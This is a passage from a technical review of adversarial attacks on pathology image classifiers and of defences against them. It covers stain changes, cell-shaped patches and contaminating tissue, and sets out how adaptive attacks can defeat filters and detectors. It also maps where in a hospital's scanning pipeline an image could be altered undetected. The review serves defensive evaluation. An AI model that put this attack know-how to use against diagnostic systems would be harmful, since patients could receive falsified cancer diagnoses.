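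maximise L(f(T(x; φ)), y) subject to d(φ, φ₀) ≤ ε

T is a type of change, such as blurring, and φ denotes its settings, such as the blur radius. The settings φ₀ leave the tile unchanged, and d measures how far φ is from φ₀. So ε limits how far the settings may move from φ₀, not how much a pixel value may change.

The toolbox's search method depends on the type of change. For stain and pixel noise, it backpropagates the gradient through the network to the settings and uses PGD to adjust them. Rotation, cropping and compression have no convenient gradient, so the toolbox tries random settings and keeps the most damaging. This random search needs only the model's output, so it also works as a black-box attack.

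In the toolbox's first demonstration, small changes of several kinds reversed the predictions of a tumour-cell detection model, which was very sensitive to stain. Yajnik and colleagues later tested their twelve transformers and two ResNets with eleven kinds of change. The scores below are AUROCs averaged over increasing strengths of change.

| Type of change | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 0.4–0.6 |
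| Stain and colour | 0.6–0.75 |
| Blur, rotation, cropping, zoom | 0.8–1.0 |

The ResNets performed poorly under stain changes as well as pixel noise. Comparing models within a row is more reliable than comparing scores between rows, because each score depends on how far its series extends. For example, every model would score badly on brightness if that series ended with almost black tiles.

The toolbox also picks the worst setting for each tile separately. On a whole slide, this could put pale tiles next to dark ones in an obvious chequerboard. To avoid notice, an attacker would have to use one setting for the whole slide or vary it gradually. That should weaken the attack, because a setting that makes one tile harder to classify may make another easier.

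### Patches disguised as cells

An adversarial patch replaces a small area of the image with a computed pattern and leaves the rest unchanged. The attacker can change the pixel values inside that area freely. The one-pixel attack is the smallest example. Larger patches tend to be conspicuous, and the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes a trade-off between avoiding detection and fooling the network.

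Kumar, Sharma and Narayan (2024), in *Attacking CNNs in Histopathology with SNAP*, tried to hide the patch by splitting it into scattered pieces shaped like cells:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

The mask m is 1 inside the pieces and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula therefore keeps the tissue x outside the pieces and shows the pattern δ inside them. The researchers started with the median colour of the tissue, a pink, and used gradients to adjust all the pieces together so that the network's output moved towards "no metastasis". They kept the colours within the range found in the image, and stopped when the attack reached 95% confidence or the step limit.

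The patch reportedly reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on lymph node tiles from 96.28% to 69.0%. However, 96.28% is the network's accuracy on its training tiles, and its accuracy on 2,000 validation tiles was 89.35%. If the 69.0% was measured on the validation tiles, the patch reduced accuracy by about 20 points instead of 27.

Accuracy may still understate the harm, because a patch that pushes every tile towards "no metastasis" causes few errors on tiles without cancer. If half the tiles contained metastasis, an accuracy of 69% could mean that the network classified every healthy tile correctly but detected only 38% of the tiles with metastasis.

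Kumar and colleagues report no control with plain pink pieces of the same shape. This matters because the pieces cover tissue, and some may have hidden the cancer, since a single pixel of metastasis in the centre makes a tile positive. The researchers also did not ask pathologists whether the pieces looked like cells.

### Tissue from another patient

Real cells from the wrong patient also end up on slides, when fragments travel on a poorly cleaned tool or float between samples in a water bath. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys that found such contaminants on up to 3% of slides, with an average size of one square millimetre. In these surveys, 0.4% of the contaminants were judged to carry a high risk of misdiagnosis. At those rates, a hospital that makes a million slides a year would have up to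 about 120 high-risk slides.

Pathologists learn to recognise and ignore foreign tissue. Irmakci and colleagues tested whether a prostate cancer detector also ignores it. The detector extracts features with ConvNeXt, a CNN, and combines them by attention. The researchers left the patient's tiles unchanged and added tiles from one slide of a bladder tumour. The table shows how many cancer-free biopsies the detector then classified as cancerous.

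| Bladder tiles added to each biopsy | False alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 314 |
| Random, 10 for every 100 prostate tiles | About 51 of 314 |
| Random, as many as the prostate tiles | About 197 of 314 |
| The ten tiles with the most attention | 306 of 316 |

This is an unusually direct comparison of average and worst cases, because all the added tiles are real tissue from the same slide. For a biopsy of 1,000 tiles, adding ten chosen tiles did more damage than adding 1,000 random ones. At the stated magnification, those ten tiles cover about 0.14 square millimetres (the article gives 0.033), much less than an average contaminant. Choosing them requires the model's attention scores but not its gradients.

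The bladder slide contained a low-grade tumour, so the detector was responding to abnormal tissue, though from the wrong organ and patient. The researchers used only one slide per type of tissue, and another bladder slide might cause fewer errors. Colon and fallopian tube tissue had smaller effects on the same detector.

Such errors have also occurred without anyone inducing them. Irmakci and colleagues cite a test of a pancreatic cancer detector on 34 slides, in which the only false positive came from stomach tissue that the needle had picked up on its way to the pancreas. They point out that nobody had yet observed an attacker in digital pathology, whereas contaminants were already present. *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* (2023) also describes attacks on healthcare models as less likely than small changes caused by stains and scanners.

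### Losses from new stains and hospitals

Stain changes that aren't designed to fool the network usually do much less damage than an attack. Schoenpflug and colleagues tested 306 models that detect signs of a DNA-repair defect in bowel cancer. They built a library from 11 staining protocols and seven scanners and chose four extreme conditions from it: strong stain, weak stain, dyes close in colour and dyes far apart in colour. They then recoloured slide images from 738 patients to match each condition.

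The median change in AUROC was less than 0.6 percentage points in every condition. The largest drop for any model was 7.78 points, which occurred when the two dyes were close in colour. By comparison, the strongest of the three low-strength PGD attacks in the kidney study lowered the ResNet's AUROC by 53 points.

The comparison makes the models look slightly better than they are. Every patient's slide received the same simulated stain, so the scores tended to shift in the same direction, and Schoenpflug and colleagues acknowledge that AUROC can miss such a shift.

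Ten of the 306 models had an AUROC above 0.90 and a difference of less than 0.03 between their best and worst conditions. None of the five models that used RetCCL, a ResNet-50 pretrained on pathology slides, was among them. Five models are too few to show that the architecture was the cause, especially since their developers had trained them differently from most of the others.

*A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* (2026) provides a second comparison with CNNs, on outlining tissue in stomach and bowel cancer. Changing the haematoxylin by 10% lowered the transformer's Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, from 0.847 to 0.823, and changing the eosin by 15% lowered it to 0.812. The scores of two CNNs, ResNet-50 and U-Net++, fell significantly more.

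Those studies recoloured images by computer. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on real slides of soft tissue tumours, varying the staining and scanning. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN performed fairly well despite these variations, particularly when the training set included a few slides with different stains.

Slides from different hospitals differ in more than their stain. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) presents PathoROB, a benchmark that measures how strongly such differences affect foundation models. It covers 28 types of tissue from 34 medical centres. Its main measure, the robustness index, compares the biological information in a model's features with the information about where the slide came from. The index is high if a tumour tile's nearest neighbours are tumours from other hospitals,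 and low if they are healthy tiles from the same hospital.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that none of the 20 models tested in the preprint was fully robust, with scores ranging from 0.463 to 0.877, and that models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, a slide's hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently called a malignant tile normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. An attacker who knew of such an association could try to give a cancer slide that hospital's colours.

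Yajnik and colleagues tested a broader kind of shift on their fourteen models. They grouped similar tiles within each class into five clusters, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so that the test tiles looked unlike the training tiles. The mean AUROC was 0.02 lower than with random splits on bowel tissue and 0.23 lower on PanNuke. Part of the PanNuke drop arises because its random splits put tiles from the same patients in both training and test sets, which inflates the starting score. The AUROC of the better transformers, such as Virchow2 and UNI2, fell by about 0.07 on average, while that of the ResNets and some smaller transformers fell by up to 0.36.

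### Whether natural robustness predicts resistance to attack

A model that fails under ordinary variation is also open to attack, because an attacker can reproduce the variation that breaks it. But a model that withstands ordinary variation may still be open to other attacks. In the six-setting example, a network could be unaffected by all six settings and still respond strongly to pixel noise, which can vary in 150,528 independent directions.

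Some results suggest that the two kinds of robustness go together. In the tests by Yajnik and colleagues, Virchow2 and UNI2 did well both under searched changes and on unfamiliar tiles, and the ResNets did badly on both. *MorphGen* (2025) reports that one training method gave the highest accuracy on CAMELYON17 lymph node tiles both under common corruptions, such as blur and compression, and under PGD. But agreement at the top and bottom of a ranking is weak evidence about the models in between. The large H-Optimus models, for instance, did well on unfamiliar tiles but had no advantage over mid-sized models under searched changes.

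A model that is less affected by hospital differences can still be more vulnerable to adversarial noise, as Virchow2 shows. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), which introduced the robustness index, reported that Virchow2 was the only model whose features reflected cancer type more than hospital. Yet the universal noise pattern of Wang and colleagues damaged it more than Prov-GigaPath, which ranked below Virchow2 under the changes found by the toolbox's search. The pattern was made using UNI2-h, so Virchow2 may have been more affected simply because its features resemble that model's.

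A model that is robust to one kind of natural change isn't always robust to another. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models by their robustness to non-biological differences and found that the rankings agreed closely across datasets, with a correlation of about 0.90. But when Schoenpflug and colleagues varied only the stain, models built on Virchow2 were less robust than those built on UNI2-h or H-Optimus-1, contrary to earlier reports.

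Measuring accuracy on clean images cannot replace either test. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022) found practically no correlation (−0.02) between networks' validation error and their error on corrupted lymph node tiles. In the staining study, models with a higher AUROC tended to vary less between stains, but the correlation was weak (−0.28).

Measuring both kinds of robustness on many models and correlating the results would give a better answer. *THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 23 foundation models, includes tests for both. It measures how far a model's features move when a tile's contrast or saturation changes, for example, and how much accuracy the model loses under PGD.

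## Defences and how they have held up

Developers can defend a classifier by retraining it, altering images before classification, or checking images for signs of tampering. Most of these defences stop the attack they were designed for. Adaptive attacks are harder to stop because the attacker knows the defence and designs the noise to get past it. Researchers have tested only some of the defences proposed for pathology against adaptive attacks.

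### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every value of δ between −ε and +ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training tiles. The inner maximum is the attacker's task, which is to find the noise δ that raises the loss L the most. The outer minimum is the developer's task, which is to find weights that keep the loss low despite that noise. Training alternates between the two:

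1. Take a batch of tiles and their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run a few steps of PGD to find damaging noise for each tile.
3. Hold the noise fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked tiles.
4. Discard the noise and start again with a new batch, because noise computed for the old weights may not fool the new ones.

In the linear example used earlier, the worst noise at ε = 0.0015 lowers the tumour logit by 2.26, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training on attacked tiles therefore favours networks in which that sum is small. It removes many small weights that each improve the diagnosis slightly but together make the network much easier to attack. Some of these weights carry real information, which is one reason adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images. The drop in accuracy was negligible on kidney slides in 2022 and small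 on stomach slides.

The method also slows training. Each PGD step requires a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to the pixels, so with five steps training takes about six times as long. The protection also depends on the attack used in training. The retrained kidney networks resisted other attacks that stayed within the same pixel limit, but they did not resist noise that was much stronger, and most of them did worse against an attack that removes fine detail.

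### Hierarchical training on brain tumour images

The noise in that 2022 training was weaker than half a grey level. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* presents HSAT, a method that trains networks on noise of up to eight grey levels (ε = 8/255), which would survive in an ordinary image file. The networks trained this way were a ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, WideResNet-50.

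The images came from OpenSRH, a public collection of brain tumour images from 303 patients in seven classes. They were taken during surgery using stimulated Raman histology, a laser technique that images fresh tissue without wax, haematoxylin or eosin. The results may not carry over to standard stained slides.

HSAT needs no diagnoses during training. It uses contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give related images similar features. For an image with features z and a related image with features h, the loss is

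L = −log[ exp(z·h/τ) / Σ exp(z·p/τ) ]

The sum runs over all the other images p in the batch, including the related one, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.5, the related image has a similarity of 0.9 and two unrelated images have 0.1 each. The loss is then 0.34. If an attack lowers the similarity of the related image to 0.1, the loss rises to 1.10.

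Earlier self-supervised adversarial training methods treated only altered copies of the same tile as related. HSAT also treats tiles from the same slide and tiles from the same patient as related, since they share a diagnosis. In each training step, five iterations of PGD raise the sum of the losses for these three levels by pushing a tile's features away from those of all related tiles. The network then learns to bring them back together.

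The researchers tested each network by freezing it and assigning each tile from 60 other patients the class of the training tiles with the most similar features. They attacked those tiles with ten steps of PGD, which minimised the similarity between a tile's original and altered features. The table shows the accuracy of the ResNet-50s that started from ImageNet weights, before and after an attack at ε = 8/255.

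| Training | Tiles | Slides | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 80.1% → 13.1% | 85.6% → 10.5% | 86.7% → 11.7% |
| Adversarial, tile level only | 50.8% → 50.3% | 60.3% → 60.7% | 58.3% → 60.0% |
| Adversarial, all three levels (HSAT) | 66.5% → 57.0% | 77.4% → 71.2% | 78.3% → 70.0% |

The abstract's average gain of 54.31% is the difference in accuracy under attack between the first and last rows, in percentage points, averaged over tiles, slides and patients. HSAT gains only 7 to 11 points over adversarial training at tile level. All of that gain comes from better accuracy on clean images, since the tile-level network lost almost nothing under attack and HSAT lost 6 to 10 points. Adding the slide level produced most of the improvement, and the patient level added about two points more.

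HSAT lowers clean accuracy by 13.6 points for tiles and 8.3 for patients, a much larger loss than in the 2022 study. By these figures, the HSAT network would diagnose more patients correctly overall only if an attacker altered the images of more than one patient in eight. With HSAT, a hospital that expects few attacks would get more wrong answers on unaltered slides, although it might accept that in exchange for protection if those attacks were aimed at particular people.

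The test may also overstate the robustness of the adversarially trained networks. The tile-level network classified slides and patients slightly better under attack than before, which an effective attack should not allow. The attack moved features away from their original position without regard to class, so much of that movement may not have made misclassification more likely. In the published reviews of *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*, one senior reviewer recommended rejection because all the attacks were old and AutoAttack was missing. The researchers replied to other reviewers that the gain was still 48% at 16/255, and that training HSAT takes about as much computation as training the tile-level method, but they gave no running times.

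Noise from substitute networks lowered the performance of HSAT networks by only 3–4% on average, compared with 25–30% for networks without adversarial training. On tiles, the most damaging substitute for each HSAT network was the other HSAT network. For example, noise from the HSAT WideResNet-50 lowered the HSAT ResNet-50's performance by 3.6 points, while noise from ordinary networks lowered it by between 1.4 and 2.6. On slides, however, an ordinary ResNet-101 did more damage to the HSAT ResNet-50 than the HSAT WideResNet-50 did (4.3 points against 3.1). Using an HSAT network as the substitute may therefore help an attacker, but not in every case.

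### Training a whole-slide model

HSAT hardens the network that processes tiles. Hardening a complete slide classifier is more difficult because it takes more memory. An attacker can store the features of unaltered tiles and reuse them, but a developer who retrains the feature extractor can't, because each weight update changes the features of every tile. Each training step would therefore need the intermediate results for the whole slide, which are too large for a standard graphics card.

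Yao tried two ways around this for CLAM, the attention model that ten altered tiles could mislead. Partial training retrains only the attention model and leaves the ResNet-50 extractor unchanged. The developer attacks the tiles that receive the most attention, extracts their features and trains on these in place of the originals. Full-pipeline training updates both the extractor and the attention model. Only the attacked tiles pass through the extractor, and stored features represent the rest of the slide, so the gradient has to travel back through just a few tiles.

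When attacks altered ten tiles by up to three grey levels, both methods restored accuracy to its level on clean slides. After full-pipeline training with five altered tiles per slide, the model also withstood attacks on more than five tiles. Yao shows these results in charts, without exact figures.

Yao considers partial training "unsubstantiated" in theory, despite its good results. Mądry and colleagues' formula assumes that an attacked example lies close to the original. This holds for pixels but not for the features that the attention model receives, because the extractor turns a tiny change in pixels into a large change in features. The attention model must therefore learn to treat two distant points as the same tile, with no limit on how far an attack can move the features. It could learn to recognise the displaced features it has seen and still fail on others.

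Full-pipeline training avoids that objection, but the model might learn to recognise attacked tiles by a difference that exists only in training. The stored features come from the original extractor, while the attacked tiles go through the updated one. In use, all tiles pass through the same extractor, so this difference would disappear.

A more basic doubt is whether Yao tested the retrained models against noise computed for them. Yao used a one-step attack and refers to an "adversarial dataset" that others can download, which suggests that the noise was computed once, on the original model. If so, the retrained models resisted noise made for a different model, and an attacker who computed new noise for them might still succeed.

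### A denoiser for graph models

Heidari Gheshlaghi and colleagues tried to clean the features of attacked slides before grading prostate cancer. Their model links a slide's tiles in a graph and then fits a small network to that graph alone, by minimising

½ ‖x − f_θ(z)‖²

where x holds the tile features, z is random noise and f_θ(z) is the network's reconstruction of x. The denoising network has no training beforehand. It relies on the tendency of such networks to reproduce regular structure before they reproduce noise, so the researchers stop the fitting early and pass the reconstruction to a transformer for grading.

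The model's accuracy fell from 81.3% on clean slides to 77.9% when half of the slides had altered pixels. This 3.4-point drop was slightly larger than that of the graph networks and the ViT without a denoiser, which lost about three points, but the model was the most accurate in the comparison throughout. When the attack changed links in the graph instead, its accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

The published comparison doesn't include the same model without the denoiser, so the advantage may come from the rest of the design. The attack was also mild. Its pixel noise was generated using a different network, so the results don't show how the denoiser would handle noise designed to pass through it.

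### Random noise and blurring

Altering the input takes much less computation than retraining. Liu and colleagues misled slide-level foundation models by attacking one tile per slide. They then added random noise of at most one grey level to all tiles as a defence. Each cell of the table lists accuracy without an attack, under attack, and under attack with the noise added.

| Model | Cancer in lymph nodes | Kidney cancer subtype |
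|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 84.3% / 56.2% / 86.6% | 96.4% / 90.2% / 95.5% |
| PRISM | 95.3% / 58.6% / 95.6% | 90.0% / 52.9% / 89.4% |
| TITAN | 98.3% / 42.8% / 98.5% | 94.5% / 79.3% / 94.3% |

Surprisingly, the recovery is almost complete. In the linear example, an attack of four grey levels would shift the logit by 23.6, and random noise of one level would change that shift by only about 0.015. If such weak noise can undo the attack, the perturbations must depend on the exact pixel values for which the attacker computed them.

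Liu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They computed all the perturbations without the random noise and added the noise afterwards. An attacker who expected the noise could compute the gradient for many random versions of the tile, average the results and keep the changes that work on most of them. This takes more computing time but no more access. Until somebody tests such an attack, the results in the table are evidence only that the noise stops attackers who don't know about it.

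Wang and colleagues tested a defence that passes tiles through a low-pass filter, which removes the finest detail from an image. Their universal noise pattern consists largely of fine detail, so the filter restored most of the lost accuracy in seven foundation models.

The filter removes fine detail from the tissue as well. Unfiltered tiles, which were 112 micrometres wide, could record patterns repeating every micrometre. The mildest of three settings removed detail finer than about 2.2 micrometres, and the strongest removed detail finer than about 11, which is wider than many cell nuclei. Wang and colleagues call the loss of quality clinically unacceptable. That seems too strict for the mildest setting, since a hospital could filter only the software's copy and leave the pathologist's image sharp. The loss would then matter only as far as it made the software less accurate.

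The adaptive attack is the more serious problem. Because the filter is a fixed calculation, gradients can pass through it, so Wang and colleagues could include it when they computed a new pattern. The optimisation then favoured noise that the filter would let through. Even with the filter in place, the new pattern sharply reduced the accuracy of UNI2-h, the model used to make it, while remaining faint. It also worked on the other six models, whose gradients the researchers had not used.

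### Detecting attacked images and combining models

A detector flags images that look altered, without changing the classifier. Wang and colleagues trained two detectors, which caught more than 99% of tiles carrying their universal pattern. The smaller one has 0.69 million parameters, so running it on every tile would add little to the computation a large foundation model already requires.

They also propose that, after an alarm, the laboratory scan the glass slide again on site. If the new image passes the detector, someone probably altered the first one during storage or transfer. If it fails, the laboratory scans a reference slide known to be clean. If that also triggers an alarm, the scanner is the likely source of the problem; otherwise, the patient's slide is. Rescanning helps because someone with access only to the image files can't change the tissue. It complements file integrity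 checks, which can detect an altered file without analysing the image.

High detection rates for a known pattern are weak evidence that a detector would stop an attacker who has a copy of it. Such an attacker could minimise both the similarity of the features and the detector's alarm score. Yao's work gives a small example. Attacked tiles were detectable because they drew extreme attention, but one extra gradient step removed most of that sign.

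Another option is an ensemble, which combines the answers of several networks. It helps only if the same noise doesn't fool most of its members in the same way. Wang and colleagues did not test an ensemble, but one of their noise patterns reduced the accuracy of all seven foundation models, so a majority of members could be wrong at once. The models made different errors, though, and with nine tissue types the wrong votes might be scattered enough for the correct answer to still get the most votes. With only two possible answers, cancer and benign, all the wrong votes would go to the same answer. An attacker could also compute the noise on several models together, as Wang and colleagues did to improve transfer.

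### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

The evidence for the defences described so far is experimental, and a better attack may defeat them. Certified robustness instead means having a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the network's answer. The usual method for large networks is randomised smoothing, in which the software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent answer.

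*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved how large a perturbation this can withstand. In the notation of *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), the radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and p the probability that the network gives the correct answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 2.33 for p = 0.99. No perturbation with an L2 length of R or less can then change the answer. The proof works for any architecture, CNNs included.

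The 2019 paper demonstrated the method on everyday photographs, but its formula can also give an estimate for a pathology tile. If σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is noise of 64 grey levels, and the network still classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly, the radius is 0.58. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour tile, this allows a change of 0.0015 per value, or 0.38 of a grey level. Even this heavy noise would therefore guarantee protection only up to the "high" attack strength of the kidney study, a change so small that rounding in an image file erases it. To cover a change of one full grey level at every value, σ would have to be 0.65, and the noise would obscure the tissue.

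By the same formula, normally distributed noise of one grey level would give a radius of 0.009 at p = 0.99, while a change of four grey levels across one of Liu and colleagues' 512 by 512 tiles has a length of 13.9. Their one-grey-level defence may work in practice, but this proof gives it almost no support.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. The software can only estimate p by sampling, so with 1,000 noisy copies per tile, a slide of 13,255 tiles would need more than 13 million runs of the network. A guarantee for single tiles would still have to be carried through the aggregation step before it applied to the diagnosis.

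### Fine-tuning foundation models

Training a model to be less sensitive to ordinary variation may also give it some protection against attacks. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten foundation models so that differences between scanners and stains would affect their features less. They did not design the method to resist adversarial noise, but they tested the models on THUNDER, which includes an adversarial attack score (lower is better).

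All ten scores improved, with the average falling from 35.3 to 26.2. Virchow2 improved the most, from 31.1 to 7.7, while Phikon-v2 improved only from 41.9 to 38.8. Performance on clean images also mostly rose, although adversarial training usually lowers it. The average score across 63 slide-level tasks went from 54.9 to 56.6.

Gains in robustness to attack did not track gains in natural robustness. Phikon-v2 had the largest gain on the PathoROB robustness index, from 0.47 to 0.81, but the second-smallest gain on the attack score. Virchow2's index was already high and rose only from 0.86 to 0.92. Its protection against attack evidently did not come only from having less information about the hospital in its features.

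*MorphGen* offers some further support, since the two training methods that did best against PGD in its comparison both align the features of related images. Tests with stronger attacks are still needed for both studies, and it would be especially useful to test whether Wang and colleagues' universal pattern still works on the fine-tuned Virchow2. Wang and colleagues suggest adding such patterns to adversarial training.

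### What a sound evaluation includes

A defence has to be tested with an attack computed on the defended system. If the defence is a filter, the attacker passes the gradient through it, and if it adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If the network has been retrained, the attacker computes new adversarial noise after the retraining. A defence tested only against noise made for the undefended model has faced a transfer attack, which is much easier to withstand.

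Evaluators should test a defence with more than one attack. AutoAttack is a reasonable minimum, because its black-box component can succeed where misleading gradients cause PGD to fail. Evaluators should also raise ε until the network fails. Accuracy ought to approach zero as the noise becomes overwhelming, and if it levels off, as it nearly did for the tile-level network in the HSAT study, the attack is probably flawed. The values of ε should include the range from one grey level to about 20, which an attacker could deliver in an image file. At least one attack should make changes of a kind not assumed in training, such as removing detail or changing the stain.

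Evaluating a defence requires testing the same model with and without it, on both clean and attacked images. A defence can make a model less accurate under attack. Wang and colleagues tested robustness tokens, which are extra inputs, on several transformers, and the tokens lowered Virchow's accuracy under attack from 24.5% to 19.9%.

Sabouri Rad and colleagues describe their lung cancer method as the "first comprehensive solution to adversarial vulnerability in histopathological analysis", but they don't report its accuracy under attack. Their evidence is that two measures of the distance to the decision boundary had a correlation of 0.64 on validation slides, and that accuracy on clean slides improved. Such indirect evidence can't replace testing the method against an attack.

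The final test of a diagnostic product should use whole stained slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. The evaluators would save the adversarially altered images as ordinary compressed files, run the complete software on them, and count missed cancers and false alarms at the threshold the hospital uses.

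## Why diagnostic systems in hospitals are exposed

Anyone attacking a classifier in use needs a motive for changing its output and a way to alter the image. Researchers have described plausible motives and several points of access, but nobody appears to have confirmed such an attack on a pathology model in a hospital.

### Who might gain from a wrong answer

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) looked for motives for such attacks in American health insurance. Hospitals and doctors earn more when an insurer approves a claim, insurers save money when they refuse one, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to help them decide. The article puts medical fraud at $250 billion. Some providers invent claims, and others bill for a more expensive service than they performed.

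Doctors sometimes choose accurate billing codes to get a claim approved, which is not fraud. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to list the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expected image attacks to develop in the same way. If an insurer paid for the removal of a mole only when a classifier called it malignant, fraudsters might first submit pictures of other patients' moles. Once the insurer checked whose mole it was, they would need to alter the right patient's picture imperceptibly. A drug company could add noise to images taken after treatment if regulators accepted an algorithm's measurements as trial results. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane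 and colleagues (2018) imagine an insurer that alters mildly abnormal eye images so that it has to pay for fewer operations.

If an insurer paid for an expensive cancer drug only when software predicted a certain biomarker from a pathology slide, both the insurer and whoever was seeking payment would have a reason to influence the prediction. This was hypothetical in 2019, when Finlayson wrote in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* that he could find no insurer or regulator using image classifiers for approvals.

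The 2019 article does not argue that anyone would use an attack to harm a particular patient. In the FAQ, Finlayson calls this possible in theory but unlikely, because people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade and few seemed motivated to do it. This reasoning is sound for most patients but weaker for someone like a head of state, whom more people may want to harm.

### Easier ways to falsify a diagnosis

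Adversarial noise is useful mainly to an attacker who can change the image but not the result. For example, a laboratory that sends slides to an insurer's software can alter the files but can't edit the software's output. Someone who can alter a slide file can often also rewrite the report or swap two patients' labels, neither of which requires computing a gradient. An attacker with full control of a hospital's systems therefore has little reason to use adversarial noise.

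Adversarial noise also gives attackers an advantage if somebody checks the case. A falsified report contradicts the slide, so the next pathologist to view the slide may notice. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues point out that software could detect a swapped image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarial change leaves those distinctive features in place. The researchers don't discuss tissue slides, where a laboratory that suspects a swap can re-examine the original glass slide or test the tissue's DNA. They add that attackers could choose borderline cases, in which experts already disagree and a wrong answer would arouse little suspicion.

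According to Finlayson's FAQ, diagnostic systems in hospitals are exposed partly because doctors who would never submit another patient's image might still rotate or rescale a genuine one, or pick the most favourable of several.

An attacker at one point in the hospital network could also add a universal pattern to every slide image that passes through, which could make the attack worth the effort. Rewriting hundreds of reports instead would take more work and leave more contradictions.

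### The record of real incidents

In 2019 Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". Irmakci and colleagues reported the same for digital pathology in 2023. No confirmed attack on a clinical pathology model appears to have become public since.

This is only moderately reassuring, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary misclassification and hospitals have little reason to search old slides for adversarial noise. But criminals who break into hospitals have simpler ways to make money, such as ransomware. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 ransomware attacks on Ascension Health and Change Healthcare, which forced hospitals to cancel procedures and return to paper charts.

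### Products on the market

Only seven AI products that read tissue slides had received US authorisation by 28 April 2026, according to *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. Four are older systems, from 2004 to 2009, that score specially stained markers. The table shows the other three.

| Product | FDA decision | Output | What is public about the network |
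|---|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | September 2021 | The spot most suspicious for cancer | Deep CNN (version 1.0) |
| Galen Second Read | January 2025 | Alert and heatmap for a possible missed cancer | Deep CNN |
| ArteraAI Prostate | July 2025 | Ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer | Deep learning on self-supervised features |

The count doesn't include ArteraAI Breast, which the FDA has also cleared, presumably later. It lists Genius Cervical AI separately because that product examines loose cells from cervical smears. Genius Cervical AI also uses a CNN, according to Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026).

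That comparison covers Genius Cervical AI and the three products in the table. It describes tests of accuracy, of pathologists using the software and, for ArteraAI Prostate, of patients' outcomes over many years, but no adversarial tests. The companies may have run some as part of their confidential security work, but a hospital can't assume they did.

Europe has no single authority whose decisions could be counted in this way. Manufacturers put the CE mark on their own products, although an independent organisation called a notified body first assesses most new cancer diagnostics. MSIntuit, the bowel cancer screening tool built on a ResNet-50, has a CE mark. Outsiders' knowledge of its network comes from its developers' scientific publications.

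### From the scanner to the model

A slide image passes through several systems before a network reads it. The FDA's decision summary for ArteraAI Prostate, reproduced in Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate*, describes the route for one product:

1. The laboratory scans the slide, and staff check that the image is sharp and shows all the tissue.
2. A user uploads the file through a web portal to the company's servers.
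3. A converter turns the scanner's own format, iSyntax, into TIFF, a general image format.
4. The model computes the risk, and the server puts it into a PDF report.
5. A pathologist confirms that the uploaded image contains cancer, approves the report and releases it to the patient's doctor.

Galen Second Read also runs in the cloud. Goodpaster (2026) announces in *Proscia Receives New FDA 510(k) Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* that the FDA has cleared cloud deployment for a platform on which pathologists view slides for primary diagnosis. A cloud provider may well protect files better than a hospital's own servers do, but using one adds another organisation and another connection to the route the files take.

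Who could notice that a slide file was altered depends on the point at which it was altered. The table applies to a laboratory that records a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, as soon as the scanner has saved it.

| Where someone alters the image | Does the pathologist see the altered version? | Would the scanner's hash reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| On the glass or inside the scanner | Yes | No |
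| In the hospital's archive | Yes, if it happens before the reading | Yes |
| During upload to the software company | Only if the pathologist opens the uploaded copy | Yes, if the company checks |
| After conversion to another format | Usually not | No, because the converted file has a new hash |
| In memory, just before the network reads it | No | No |

The last two rows are best suited to the faintest noise, because no later rounding or compression can remove it, but they also require the deepest access.

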